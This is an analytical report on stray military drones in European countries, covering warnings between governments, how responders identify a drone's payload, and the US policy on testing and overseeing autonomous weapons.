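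Romania was slow to pass the warning on to the public. According to Libertatea, the first alert to mobile phones went out at 11:21, almost an hour and a half after Ukraine reported that four boats were about to explode. By the time of the alert, two of them had certainly exploded. A government log also records that a merchant ship reported two explosions 145 km east of Constanța at 10:45, though the ministry says the coast guard heard of them only at about 13:00. If the log is right, all four boats had exploded by about 11:00, and the danger had already passed when the authorities cleared beaches at 13:50, moving more than 1,000 people.

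### What came of Romania's requests

After the explosion, Romania asked for a permanent technical channel between its navy and Ukraine's, and the two sides agreed on procedures for promptly warning each other of dangers in the Black Sea. Romania also asked Ukraine to program every drone boat to self-destruct in a safe area, away from Romanian ports and waters, if it strayed there for any reason.

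On 20 August the coast guard reported a sea drone a few hundred metres from the Neptun Deep offshore gas project, where several hundred people were working. Calea Europeană's *Dronă marină încărcată cu explozibil, distrusă de un F-16 românesc* reports that Romania asked Ukraine about the drone through the new direct channel and learned that it was not Ukrainian. That answer was useful because it meant Ukraine had no timer setting or payload list to share. Romania sent two F-16 fighters to destroy the drone before the current carried it closer to the platform.

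The channel couldn't clear up what happened next. The pilots fired three bursts and reported that they had destroyed the drone. A coast guard ship then found a drone that seemed to have no bullet damage, so Miruță announced that there were two. Antena 3 CNN's *Radu Miruță explică de ce a anunțat două drone la Neptun Deep* reports that it was the same drone, badly damaged, and that explosives specialists blew up what remained. Miruță at first said that the drone carried explosives, withdrew the claim while experts checked, and later confirmed it.

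Romania has made less progress on having stray drones self-destruct. In July, Miruță suggested that a boat that had lost contact should detonate on entering Romanian territorial waters, after checking that it was not beside critical infrastructure (Moldovan, 2026, *Radu Miruță*). In late August he was still waiting for a formal reply. Ukraine's new defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, had told him he did not object and would see to it, according to Gândul's *Radu Miruță recunoaște senin că, la două luni distanță de la incidentul*.

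Miruță says that the change is technically possible, because the boats' electronics can trigger the charge without a radio link, and that it wouldn't hinder Ukraine's fight against Russia. That may be true, but false navigation signals could defeat a position rule, and the boats in June had probably encountered Russian electronic warfare. A boat would also need a way to detect nearby ships. A position rule would be better than a timer alone, but Romania would still need the telephone call.

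It would also need someone to answer it. Romania Insider's *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* reports that Miruță has said the armed forces are not responsible for the port's security in peacetime, and that in July several Romanian authorities were still working out who was responsible.

### The drone boat in a Greek cave

On 7 May, four weeks before the Constanța explosion, fishermen found a drone boat in a cave on the Ionian island of Lefkada. The Greek press reported that its engine was still running and that it carried explosives. Digi24, a Romanian broadcaster drawing on BBC reporting, said the fishermen alerted the coast guard, which towed the boat to the nearby port of Vasiliki.

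MarineLink's *Fishermen Find Ukrainian-Made Naval Drone in Greek Island Cave* (2026) reports that officials found three detonators after fishermen discovered the drone boat. One source said the boat was loaded with explosives, but the Greek army couldn't confirm it. Bomb disposal experts removed the batteries. Officials identified the boat as a Ukrainian-made Magura, though accounts differ on the version. They didn't know how it had reached Greece. It might have strayed after a signal failure or been part of a shipment of such boats.

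The coast guard therefore towed a boat into a harbour without knowing whether it could explode on its own. A boat with a running engine also has power for its electronics, which might include a timer. The coast guard had some reason to move it, since it was a danger to shipping and might have left the cave by itself. But at Constanța, a boat had exploded on a timer at least about 17 hours after its operators lost it. After that, a coast guard would have good reason to keep everyone away until it heard from the owner.

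Greece waited about a month for a public response from Ukraine, which owned the stray boat. *Maritime Tension* (Dubovyk, 2026) reports that Ukraine apologised in early June, after Athens had lodged a formal protest. Ukraine attributed the incident to circumstances created by Russian aggression. This explanation gave Greece no technical information about what the boat had been doing, though the two governments may have exchanged more in private.

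### Armed drones on the ground in Finland and Estonia

On 29 March, two Ukrainian drones crashed near the Finnish city of Kouvola, about 80 km from the Russian border, while Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic. Finnish police found an unexploded warhead on one of them, and specialists destroyed it in a controlled detonation within about a day of the crash. The Polish radio station RMF24 reported that searchers were still looking for the other drone between two lakes.

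Tykhyi apologised the next day, saying that Ukraine had not directed any drones at Finland and that Russian electronic warfare had most likely pushed them off course. The apology was prompt by diplomatic standards, but the police had already examined the drone and learned that it carried a warhead. A warning about the warheads would have helped most with the drone that was still missing, because anyone walking between the lakes might have come across it.

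In Estonia, the air force picked up drones on radar on 3 June 2026 and sent fighters, which couldn't confirm the radar detections. Later that day, the Estonian Defence Forces announced that no drones had been found on Estonian territory. On 10 June, someone mowing grass in Rõuge municipality found a drone carrying five kilograms of explosive. It had apparently fallen out of a tree. ERR News' *Attack drone carrying 5 kilograms of explosives found in south Estonia* reports that the security service told the public about the discovery on 22 June.

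The announcement on 3 June that no drone had been found was accurate, but a resident could reasonably have taken it to mean that none had landed. The authorities had a rough location from the start, because the radar signal had disappeared near the place where the drone later turned up. They could have told people in that area that a drone might be lying in the grass, and that they should keep away and ring 112 if they saw one.

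The 12 days between the find and the announcement are harder to excuse than the seven days before the find. Harrys Puusepp of the security service said that a large crisis exercise was taking up resources, that investigators had secured the area and that no bystanders were at risk. His explanation is plausible for this field, but other drones from the same night could have been lying elsewhere, and residents would have looked more carefully if they had known about this one.

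### The alert around Helsinki

On 15 May, Finland had advance information about the expected destination and payload of several drones, but none arrived. NV's *Фінляндія піднімала винищувачі через загрозу дронів* reports that the military expected several large drones with explosives to arrive between Helsinki and Porvoo, a town about 50 km to the east. At 03:49 the authorities told 1.8 million people in Uusimaa, the region around Helsinki, to stay indoors. The air force sent up Hornet fighters, the authorities diverted ships in the Gulf of Finland, and Helsinki airport stopped flights for several hours.

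That afternoon, the military said that no drone had entered Finnish airspace. Its deputy chief of staff for operations, Kari Nisula, said it had received information about drones that might have strayed towards Finland in connection with Ukrainian operations, according to TASR's *Fínsko po rannom varovaní nepotvrdilo žiadne drony vo svojom priestore*. He didn't say who had supplied the information.

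Finnish media disagreed about whether Ukraine had warned Finland. According to Mail.ru's *Yle*, a summary on a Russian portal, the public broadcaster Yle reported that Ukraine does not warn NATO countries about approaching drones, and that Estonia and Latvia had passed on the information that night. About two weeks after the alert, the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat reported from its own sources that Ukraine had officially warned Finland. The newspaper also said Ukraine had sent the drones towards Finland by mistake. NV's *Запустили не туди* summarises the newspaper's explanation that operators program the coordinates of targets and waypoints in advance, and that the error may have occurred at that stage.

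Helsingin Sanomat's version is stronger because it came later, from people familiar with the incident, and Mediafax reports that the Finnish Defence Forces confirmed afterwards that Ukraine had sent a warning. It may also be largely compatible with Yle's report. Estonia and Latvia could have shared what they saw while Ukraine was calling, and Yle could have been right that Ukraine didn't usually warn anyone. Mediafax also relays a Finnish press report that Ukraine would start warning Finland regularly, which suggests it hadn't been doing so.

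A mistyped coordinate would fit the area of the alert. In MTV Uutiset's *Ohjasiko näppäilyvirhe droonit kohti Suomea?*, Mikko Hyppönen, research director at the drone-detection company Sensofusion, pointed out that one small typing error separates the coordinates of the Russian oil port of Primorsk from those of a manor house in Porvoo. This is a guess, though a good one. If it is right, the drones were working correctly but following the wrong instructions, and their operators could predict their course much better than that of a jammed drone.

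It is unclear why the drones never arrived. Russian air defences may have shot them down on the way. The alert wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the authorities had to decide before they could know whether the drones would arrive. People in the region lost some sleep and an airport lost a few hours' traffic, which seems reasonable if several large warheads really were heading for the outskirts of the capital.

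Afterwards, some Finnish media speculated that Russia had steered the drones towards Finland to punish it for supporting Ukraine. Officials who knew about Ukraine's warning did not promptly correct them. The journalist Jarno Liski wrote in Helsingin Sanomat that this silence was difficult to justify.

### Latvia's political crisis

A similar silence had done damage in Latvia the week before. On 7 May, several drones entered the country from Russia, and one crashed near an oil storage site in the eastern city of Rēzekne. For several days officials avoided confirming where the drones came from, although they reportedly had evidence, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). Ukraine eventually said the drones were its own and apologised.

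On 14 May, Prime Minister Evika Siliņa announced that she would resign. The incident had exposed disagreements over national security within her coalition, so the drones triggered the crisis but were probably not its only cause. It is impossible to tell how much of the anger was about the crash rather than the delay in explaining it.

A drone's origin matters to responders as well as to politicians. A bomb disposal team that knows a drone is Ukrainian can try to get its warhead type and timer settings from Kyiv. If a government withholds the origin to avoid embarrassing an ally, it should at least tell the responders at the crash site. A Ukrainian official told the Kyiv Independent later that month that Kyiv was in "daily contact" with its Baltic allies about such incidents, but wouldn't say what measures they were discussing.

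### The five cases compared

| Case | Payload known? | Behaviour known? | Source of the information | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constanța, 5 June | Explosive, amount unpublished | Self-destruction times yes, route no | Ukraine | 16 to 22 hours from lost contact to warning | Explosion after evacuation, no injuries |
| Lefkada, 7 May | Three detonators; army couldn't confirm explosives | No | Fishermen, then Greek investigators | About a month until Ukraine's public apology | Boat towed to port and dismantled |
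| Kouvola, 29 March | Unexploded warhead, after examination | No | Finnish police | About a day until disposal | Controlled detonation |
| Rõuge, 3 June | 5 kg of explosive, after the find | Only a radar trace | A resident, then the security service | 7 days to the find, 12 more to the announcement | Area secured |
| Helsinki, 15 May | Explosives expected | Likely area of arrival | Ukraine, according to Helsingin Sanomat; Estonia and Latvia, according to Yle | Unpublished | No drone arrived; airport closed for hours |

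In Constanța and probably around Helsinki, the owner supplied information before the danger arrived, and responders used it to move or shelter people. In the other three cases, people found the drone first and specialists then worked out what it carried. Nobody reported an injury in any of the five cases, so we can't estimate from the table how many injuries a warning prevents. The best evidence that warnings work comes from Berth 78, where people near the boat had left by the time it exploded.

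Five cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and they are not a random sample, because reporters write about explosions, airport closures and apologies. Newspapers might never report a harmless boat that a coast guard towed away after a quiet call, a drone that sank, or one still lying in a forest. There is also no comparison group of similar incidents that differed only in whether the owner warned anyone.

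Almost everything in the table also comes from governments with an interest in how the incidents are explained. Ukraine benefits if people blame Russian jamming and if its warnings look prompt. Romania had to explain an undetected boat in its main port, so it was convenient to talk about Ukraine's delay. Russia wants the incidents to divide Ukraine from its supporters. The accounts may still be true, and some details, such as the times in the Romanian log, would be awkward to invent. But the causes are much less certain than the times, and for most of these drones, nobody outside Ukraine has seen the instructions they carried.

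### The alerts of November

The incidents continued through the autumn. *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat* (Hindustan Times) reports that in early November, Latvia called in NATO jets after a brief threat to its airspace and found an object near the Russian border. On 11 November, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia told people to take shelter during the night. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones had strayed into Baltic airspace while Ukraine was attacking Russia.

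One of the Lithuanian warnings covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. NATO forces tried to shoot down a drone over northern Lithuania, and people later found missile debris on the ground, according to Chronicle.lu's *Baltic Nations, Finland Issue Drone Warnings Amid Russia-Ukraine Strikes* (2026). It wasn't immediately clear whether the missile had hit anything. Responders there would therefore have had to consider two possible wrecks, the drone and the NATO missile.

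On 27 November, a drone briefly crossed into eastern Latvia, which sent up an interceptor drone. The interceptor returned, but it was unclear where the first drone had come from or whether it had been destroyed, according to Cole (2026) in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*. Estonia sounded an alert in six counties the same morning. Fakti.bg's *Estonia Scrambles Allied Fighter Jets over Drones* reports that another Estonian alert that month lasted about two hours and ended with no reported airspace violation, while Finland closed an area of sea off Kotka for nearly three and a half hours as a precaution.

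Latvia issued nine drone alerts in May, and in some cases nobody confirmed a drone, according to Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days* (2026). People who repeatedly take shelter for nothing may stop doing so. Better information from Ukraine about where its drones were heading could reduce false alerts, though it would help less with drones that jamming had pushed off course.

Estonia has published the most complete count. Its defence minister, Martin Herem, said in early December that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days that year and that six had crashed there (ERR News, *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026*, 2026). Ukraine sent thousands of drones against targets in nearby parts of Russia over the same period. If the total was only 2,000, about 2 per cent strayed into Estonia. The true share could be higher, because Estonian radars detect drones below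 100 metres only intermittently.

Herem accepts Ukraine's assurance that the drones strayed by accident, but he doesn't attribute every case to jamming. He lists human error, technical faults in the settings and Russian air defence as other possible causes, and says that nobody can give a well-founded explanation for a drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. He also says that the authorities have always informed the public of Ukrainian drones known to have entered the country, although they did so 12 days late for the one in Rõuge. On 24 August, people found pieces of another drone near Aakre, in Tartu County. The air force had issued no alert for it, and nobody knows when it came down.

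## How bomb disposal teams and police establish the payload

When no owner contacts them, police and bomb disposal teams have to work out a drone's payload from the wreck. They assume the worst at first, then relax that assumption as they learn more. Official guidance covers the first few minutes fairly well. Less is public about what specialists do afterwards, for good reason, but police reports from Ukraine and Germany show the outline.

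### The first few minutes

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises staff who find an unknown drone at an American power plant, waterworks or other essential site to secure the area, start their emergency plan, record the key details and leave the drone alone until the police take charge (*Safe Handling Considerations for Downed Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2025). By default, CISA treats the drone as both a possible bomb and a possible hacking tool, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *CISA Rolls Out New UAS Security Guides for Critical Infrastructure Operators*. At most American sites this assumption will usually be wrong. Water utilities regularly find drones on their property, as WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Three Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Security Guidance Products* (2025) notes, and many crashed drones belong to careless hobbyists. The precautions are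 still sensible, because a false alarm does little harm, such as closing a car park for an hour.

*Drone Drills* (Haider, 2024) gives similar advice to military and civilian workplaces. The paper comes from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a military research centre in Germany that sends its work to NATO members, but the paper isn't NATO policy. It covers only non-military drones, and CISA also seems to have had quadcopters in mind. The order of the steps suits a crashed Shahed just as well, but some of the numbers don't apply to one.

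Staying away comes first because it protects against nearly every payload and doesn't require identifying the drone. By Haider's rule of thumb, doubling the distance from an explosion cuts the blast pressure to about a quarter, so moving from 10 metres away to 40 cuts it to about a sixteenth.

CISA's *Recognize Suspicious UAS* (2025), a card for security staff, lists warning signs including loose wires, extra batteries, covered lights, a missing registration number and a lot of tape. A drone without any of these can still be armed. Haider points out that explosives can sit inside the casing, for example in part of the battery compartment. The list is even less useful for a factory-built attack drone, which carries its warhead inside and never had a civil registration number.

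People who have practised fire drills may leave the building while a drone is still in the air, which exposes them to it. Haider recommends moving to an inner room or corridor, with at least two walls between them and the drone. Once it has landed or crashed, they should keep clear of it and of anything it may have dropped.

### How far to move people

The size of a cordon depends on the size of the charge, which nobody knows at this stage, so CISA's card gives distances by the weight that each class of drone can carry. Haider reproduces a longer list, for bombs in general, from a 2009 fact sheet by the US Department of Homeland Security. Both give a shorter and a longer distance, which CISA calls mandatory and preferred, while Haider labels them as distances for buildings and for the open air.

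| Charge | Shorter distance | Longer distance |
|---|---|---|
| CISA: drone payload up to 1.4 kg | 21 m | 366 m |
| CISA: drone payload of 1.4 to 6.8 kg | 34 m | 518 m |
| CISA: drone payload of 6.8 to 13.6 kg | 46 m | 564 m |
| Haider: bomb of 23 kg | 46 m | 564 m |
| Haider: bomb of 227 kg | 98 m | 579 m |

CISA gives the same stand-off distances for its heaviest drone payload as for a 23 kg bomb, which leaves a margin for error. A Shahed's warhead weighs 50 to 90 kg, more than any drone payload CISA covers.

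The shorter distances follow a simple pattern. They grow roughly with the cube root of the charge:

distance in metres ≈ 16 × ∛(charge in kilograms)

This gives about 59 metres for a 50 kg warhead and 72 metres for a 90 kg one. The formula is unsuitable for setting a cordon because it ignores flying fragments, but it is useful for comparing mistakes. Confusing the two warheads changes the distance by 13 metres, while wrongly believing that there is no warhead changes it by at least 59 metres. The most valuable thing police can learn about a payload is therefore whether it contains any explosive, which matters far more than the exact weight.

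The longer distances hardly grow between 23 and 227 kg, probably because they depend more on fragments than on blast. Wroclaw Medical University recommends that passers-by stay 100 metres away, which is just beyond the shorter distance for the largest charge in the table, but fragments could still hit someone standing in an open field at that range. Romanian authorities cleared roughly 300 metres around the walnut tree, which is less than the American preferred distance for even the smallest drone payload. In a village, though, every extra hundred metres may add dozens of households to the evacuation, and people behind solid walls need less distance than people outside.

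### What to report and record

Haider advises people to get to safety before they call. His one-page form, modelled on the short message that soldiers use for medical emergencies, covers the caller's location, any injuries, the time, the drone's size, number of rotors and direction, and whether it is flying or has landed, crashed or exploded. A dispatcher can use these details to decide whom to send, and the time may matter later if there is a timer.

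For the payload, the form offers "visible" and "not visible", with room for a suspected type. This wording is sensible because a caller who has seen nothing under the wings can accurately tick "not visible", whereas "unarmed" would be a guess that others might later take as fact. The longer form for use after the incident, JAPCC's *Drone Incident After Action Report* (2024), has boxes for solid objects, liquids, powders and technical devices that the drone has dropped. Users should treat anything doubtful as a homemade bomb.

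CISA's card advises staff to keep the drone in view and note its features, but Haider advises people without training in drone defence not to watch it. They differ partly because CISA is writing for security staff and Haider for everyone in the building, but a guard behind a window is no better protected from broken glass than anyone else. A fixed camera would satisfy both. Without one, Haider's advice is safer, since a better description of the drone is rarely worth an injury.

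Records also protect the evidence. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that CISA wants sites to document who has handled the drone and its memory cards, in case of a prosecution. For festivals and matches, the International Association of Fire Chiefs' *Special Events Drone Hazard Response Checklist* says organisers should agree beforehand what responders will write down, including any visible payload, and when control of the scene passes to investigators.

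The site's staff hand over to specialists early because the checks that would establish the payload, such as opening the casing, could set off a charge. CBRNE Central reported in 2020 that a US Air Force security squadron treated every intruding drone it brought down as unexploded ordnance, setting up safety zones and calling bomb disposal, because nobody could tell what the drone was carrying.

### How specialists narrow it down

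Recognising the type of drone is the quickest way to narrow down what it may be carrying. Residents near Mykolaiv in southern Ukraine called the police about a drone lying in a field, and district officers cordoned it off before the explosives specialists came. The specialists identified it as an attack drone whose warhead had failed to go off. They put it in the highest hazard class, with up to 50 kg of explosive, and destroyed it where it lay, according to Censor.NET's *Police EOD specialists neutralize enemy drone with 50 kg of explosives*. "Up to" suggests that the figure came from the model's capacity. To blow up the whole drone in an empty field, the team needed little more than an upper limit for setting the cordon.

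Bomb disposal services also compare shapes, markings and components with databases of known munitions, which may show how a particular warhead works and what usually accompanies it. A match can mislead if somebody has altered the drone. The Geran-2 with an air-to-air missile would have matched the entry for a Geran-2, and the bomb in the Zagreb drone apparently had a non-standard filling. A homemade device may have no entry.

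Cameras let specialists inspect a suspicious object before anyone approaches it. In 2025, Swedish emergency services tested this at Kiruna by flying a drone with zoom and thermal cameras around damaged buildings. The pilot and the incident commander watched the video live and decided whether to evacuate or call an ammunition team. Civil Protection Knowledge Network's *Drones Detecting Unexploded Ordnance (UXO)* reports that they found every suspicious object the organisers had placed there. But the drone had no sensors for explosives or chemicals, so it couldn't show what was inside an object, and its cameras depended on light and a clear view.

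Sometimes the team has to move the drone before it can establish the payload. On 1 December, a Russian attack drone was hanging in trees about ten metres up on the outskirts of Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine. Police specialists thought it too dangerous to fetch by hand and brought the tree down with a small charge. They then found two fragmentation munitions of 2.5 kg each, according to UA.NEWS's *On the outskirts of Sumy, a Russian drone got stuck*. The team evidently had to choose its method before it knew exactly what the drone carried. Together the munitions weighed a tenth of the possible charge at Mykolaiv, but they would have been enough to kill someone climbing up to the drone.

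The drone's owner could save a team much of this work. The National Guard could vouch for its drone in Arkansas within hours, and Ukraine's answers helped Romania at Constanța. Specialists still have to check what the owner tells them, since a drone may have left with a different load than its paperwork lists.

### The robot at Leipzig

On the night of 4 August 2026, an employee found a drone near the south runway of Leipzig/Halle, one of Germany's largest cargo airports. The Insider's *Drone with detonator found near Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport* (2026) reports that police initially described an "unknown substance", possibly explosive, attached to it. Federal police examined the drone with a bomb disposal robot, and their specialists removed the detonator, according to *Ermittlungen durch Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Dresden und LKA Sachsen nach Sprengstofffund am Flughafen Leipzig/Halle*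 (2026), a joint statement by the prosecutors and state police.

German media later reported that the package contained the powerful explosives PETN and Semtex, and that it didn't explode because the detonator had broken off. DW's *Germany* (2026) calls this unconfirmed. The media account doesn't really contradict the official statement, because a detached detonator is still dangerous and somebody has to remove it.

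The robot dealt with one drone, but a freight aircraft that had broken off its landing because of the closure hit what was apparently a second flying object. Michigan Public's *Drone with explosives found at German airport* (2026) reports that flights stopped completely while police searched the whole site, and that the north runway reopened after about two hours. Because that time included a search for other devices, we can't use it to work out how long it took to identify the first one. The following day, the authorities were still looking for pieces of the second object.

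Finding the owner took much longer. Germany formally blamed Russia on 1 September, nearly four weeks after the robot finished its work, according to Censor.NET's *Unidentified drone has crashed near military airfield in Germany*. When the other drone crashed near the Wunstorf air base, investigators also saw no sign of a threat to the public before they knew who had flown it. Police can often reopen a site without knowing whose drone it was, if they can examine the drone.

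### Why the airframe doesn't settle the question

A police officer who correctly recognises a wrecked aircraft still doesn't know whether it was carrying missiles or a radar, because designers like interchangeable payloads that let one aircraft do several jobs. The Reaper can carry 1,701 kg on its seven external attachment points, according to General Atomics Aeronautical Systems' *MQ-9A Block 5* (2025). That is more than a third of its maximum take-off weight. The US Air Force arms it with Hellfire missiles and other weapons listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. American border officers fly the same basic aircraft, the Predator B, to look for smugglers, and General Atomics Aeronautical Systems' *MQ 9B Capability Profile II* also describes its use for scientific experiments.

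Decoys make this worse because they are useful only if they resemble the real thing. The builder of a Gerbera, Russia's cheap foam drone, can leave it empty, add a camera that sends back footage, or put in a small charge so that defenders cannot safely ignore it. Within weeks in 2025, Poland found a decoy with a self-destruct charge at Osiny and Gerberas without explosives around Lublin. Even one armed decoy in a large batch forces bomb disposal teams to visit all the others, so the attacker benefits from arming a few.

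### Illustration: sorting a hundred wrecks

Suppose 100 drones come down in one region and 20 of them are armed. If a team can deal with 10 a day and visits them in random order, an armed drone will lie there for about five days on average.

Suppose a camera drone inspects each wreck first. It flags 90 per cent of the armed ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Of the 26 wrecks it flags, 18 are armed. The team can visit all 26 in under three days, which makes the check worthwhile.

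But two armed drones are still among the 74 that looked harmless, so each of those wrecks has a 2.7 per cent chance of being armed. That is far too high to let a farmer drag one off a field. If the decoys resemble the armed drones so closely that the check catches only 60 per cent of the armed ones, it misses eight and the chance rises to 10 per cent. The remote check therefore works well for deciding which wrecks to visit first, but it is too unreliable for deciding which to skip.

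We can't estimate these numbers for a real service from the Kiruna results. The Swedes reported that they had found all the planted objects, but not how many harmless objects they had flagged. Organisers also usually want the objects they plant to be findable.

### Hazard sheets for military aircraft

The US Air Force prepares much of the information responders need about its own aircraft in advance. Technical Order 00-105E-9 collects rescue and accident information by aircraft. Firefighters mainly use it to identify hazards inside and outside the aircraft, get in, shut down its systems and rescue the people on board, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. Bomb disposal teams, accident investigators and recovery crews use it too. The data requirement behind the order, EverySpec's *Aerospace Emergency Rescue and Mishap Response Information (Emergency Services)* (2013), sets out what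 information contractors must supply and in what format.

The parts about opening canopies and freeing the crew don't apply to a drone, but the parts about fuel, batteries and shutting off power are still useful. The order is most useful near the base, because its fire department trains on the aircraft stationed there. When the Army's Shadow landed in a tree in Colorado, two states away, the nearest fire crew had no particular reason to have studied it.

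These sheets also describe a type of aircraft, and payloads change from one flight to the next. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Basic Aircraft Guide for Emergency Responders* (2021), which includes procedures for military aircraft, states that its diagrams show standard configurations and leave out customers' options and later modifications. Firefighters can learn from a sheet where a Reaper's missiles would be, but they need to ask the unit that launched it whether it is carrying any.

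### Hazards apart from the main warhead

A team that stopped searching at the first explosive it recognised, even if that was the warhead, would sooner or later miss another. The drone may also carry a separate self-destruct charge, as at Osiny, or submunitions, like those on the Shahed near Kyiv. At Sumy there were two munitions to find.

A fuel leak is a reason to approach a crashed drone quickly, but responders may need to stay back in case it carries a warhead. If nobody is trapped, firefighters can let the drone burn and protect the houses around it from a distance. Some military aircraft also carry pyrotechnics, such as flares. *RFFS Procedures for Military Aircraft Emergencies*, a guide for airport fire services, explains that these burn very hot and are hard to put out because they contain their own oxidiser. Batteries can catch fire and can power any electronics that survived the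 crash, which is one reason the Greek specialists at Lefkada removed them.

Composite materials, which many large drones use in their wings and bodies, become more dangerous after a fire. In a US Air Force briefing on crash sites, Richard Chacon treats broken composites as usually no more than a nuisance but burnt ones as a significant health hazard. Burnt composites release fibres and dust, their layers can fall apart at a slight touch, and the wind carries light pieces around the site. The inside may also keep burning after the surface flames go out. An investigator can therefore still breathe in something harmful the next morning, when the bomb disposal team has left and the wreck looks cold.

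Non-lethal payloads vary the most. CISA's *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025) lists cameras, thermal sensors, jammers, sprayers, devices for breaking into wireless networks and mechanisms for dropping things. Each calls for a different precaution. Everyone should stay back from a sprayer or tank, and Haider warns that symptoms of poisoning may take hours or days to appear, so a police officer who feels fine may still have been poisoned. A hacking device is harmless to touch but can attack the site's network from where it lies, which is why Haider recommends turning off wireless connections. A camera may still be transmitting, which in wartime could show the enemy where the bomb disposal team is standing.

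### What the guidance and police reports can prove

The CISA and JAPCC guides offer expert judgement, based on well-understood physics for blast and on common sense for most of the rest. Neither guide reports how often people who followed it avoided harm. Another CISA checklist, *Protect Critical Infrastructure and Public Gatherings*, also recommends regular exercises, which could at least show whether staff remember the steps.

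The reports from Mykolaiv and Sumy come from the police, who have more reason to publicise a drone they destroyed safely than an empty decoy that kept a village cordoned off for two days. The reports are good evidence that the sequence of call, cordon, inspection and disposal can work under fire, but they don't show how often specialists first misjudge a payload or how long identification typically takes.

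None of these guides and reports measures whether better payload information reduces injuries or delay. The Kiruna trial came closest. Responders who took part felt safer and more confident, but the Civil Protection Knowledge Network notes that quantitative measures were still in development.

Delay would be easier to study than injuries. A police service could record when the first call came, when specialists identified the payload, how many people had to leave home and when they returned. It could then compare incidents in which the owner supplied information with similar ones in which nobody did. The comparison would need care, because owners are more likely to help with drones that are easy to identify anyway. Injuries would be much harder to study. If one call-out in 500 injured somebody, 1,000 call-outs would produce about two injuries, too few to show whether better information had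 halved the risk. Ukraine is one of the few places with enough cases. In the 24 hours before the police felled the tree at Sumy, Russian forces carried out nearly 60 strikes in that region alone.

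## Tests of whether operators understand the weapons they command

Operators can warn a coast guard or a foreign navy only about behaviour they understand themselves. The Patriot crew in 2003 had little preparation for false alarms, and several provisions of Directive 3000.09 address this kind of ignorance.

### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be tested realistically against an enemy who adapts and takes practical countermeasures, so a few flights against a passive target in good weather would not be enough. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which roughly means things the weapon does that nobody designed into it.

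Testing continues after the weapon enters service. When engineers change the software, testers check that the critical safety features still work and look for new operating states, or modes, such as searching, circling or returning. A state transition matrix shows which modes can follow which, and if it changes, the whole weapon may need testing again. The matrix would be very useful to a neighbouring air force because it could show whether a drone circling after a lost link can still switch to attacking.

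Operators should get feedback on the system's status, a clear view of which actions they will take and which the system will take, and procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have had the necessary training.

| Provision | What the operator should get | What a responder may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | Good reason to trust the weapon in likely conditions | The test results |
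| Readable interface | A clear division of work between person and machine | Any view of the screen |
| System status | Current information while the link works | The status after the link fails |
| Time and area limits | A boundary for attacks | The place where the weapon comes down afterwards |
| Activation and deactivation | A way to switch functions off | Confirmation that the warhead is safe |

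Deactivation is the easiest of these to misunderstand. Switching off target selection stops a weapon from choosing new targets but leaves the detonator in the warhead.

The directive gives no measure of "readily understandable", such as a minimum score for operators on a comprehension test or a limit on their workload. A programme could try to satisfy the wording with a short course and a questionnaire, or with an experiment in which the machine sometimes gives bad advice. Only the experiment would show whether operators notice the bad advice.

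Three senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The second review covers the interface, the training and whether engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases and ships are exempt from these reviews but still need testing. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the process works, because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have been through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

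### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the department to complete the update by 3 September and review the text every year after that. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and correct it as needed. A weapon that has lost its communications link hardly meets that definition, however well it behaves, because nobody can monitor or correct it. The definition of robustness is more useful to responders because it covers performance outside the intended operating conditions. The memorandum doesn't define predictability or understandability.

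Under another clause, no company should have the power to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This protects soldiers from a supplier that changes its mind during a war. It also means that police dealing with a stray American weapon shouldn't expect the manufacturer to be able to switch it off, and would have to reach the US government.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona sent the defence secretary his objections. Gallego (2026) argued that a rushed update that weakened the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could deliberately provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. He asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, including whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in or crossing their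 territory, and how often. That question is the most important of the six for responders abroad, because a briefing could reach them before anything went wrong.

It is unclear whether the department has issued a new directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2 December 2026) covers the timetable for the Pentagon's planned drone command and doesn't mention one, but this is weak evidence because the article is about something else. The Pentagon also changed its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, as the Bloomberg report on NDTV revealed, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove that the directive is unchanged. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex. For now, outsiders have only the 2023 text and can't say what a revision has changed or will change.

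Congress may limit the changes. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would write the 2023 directive into law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final bill in mid-November.

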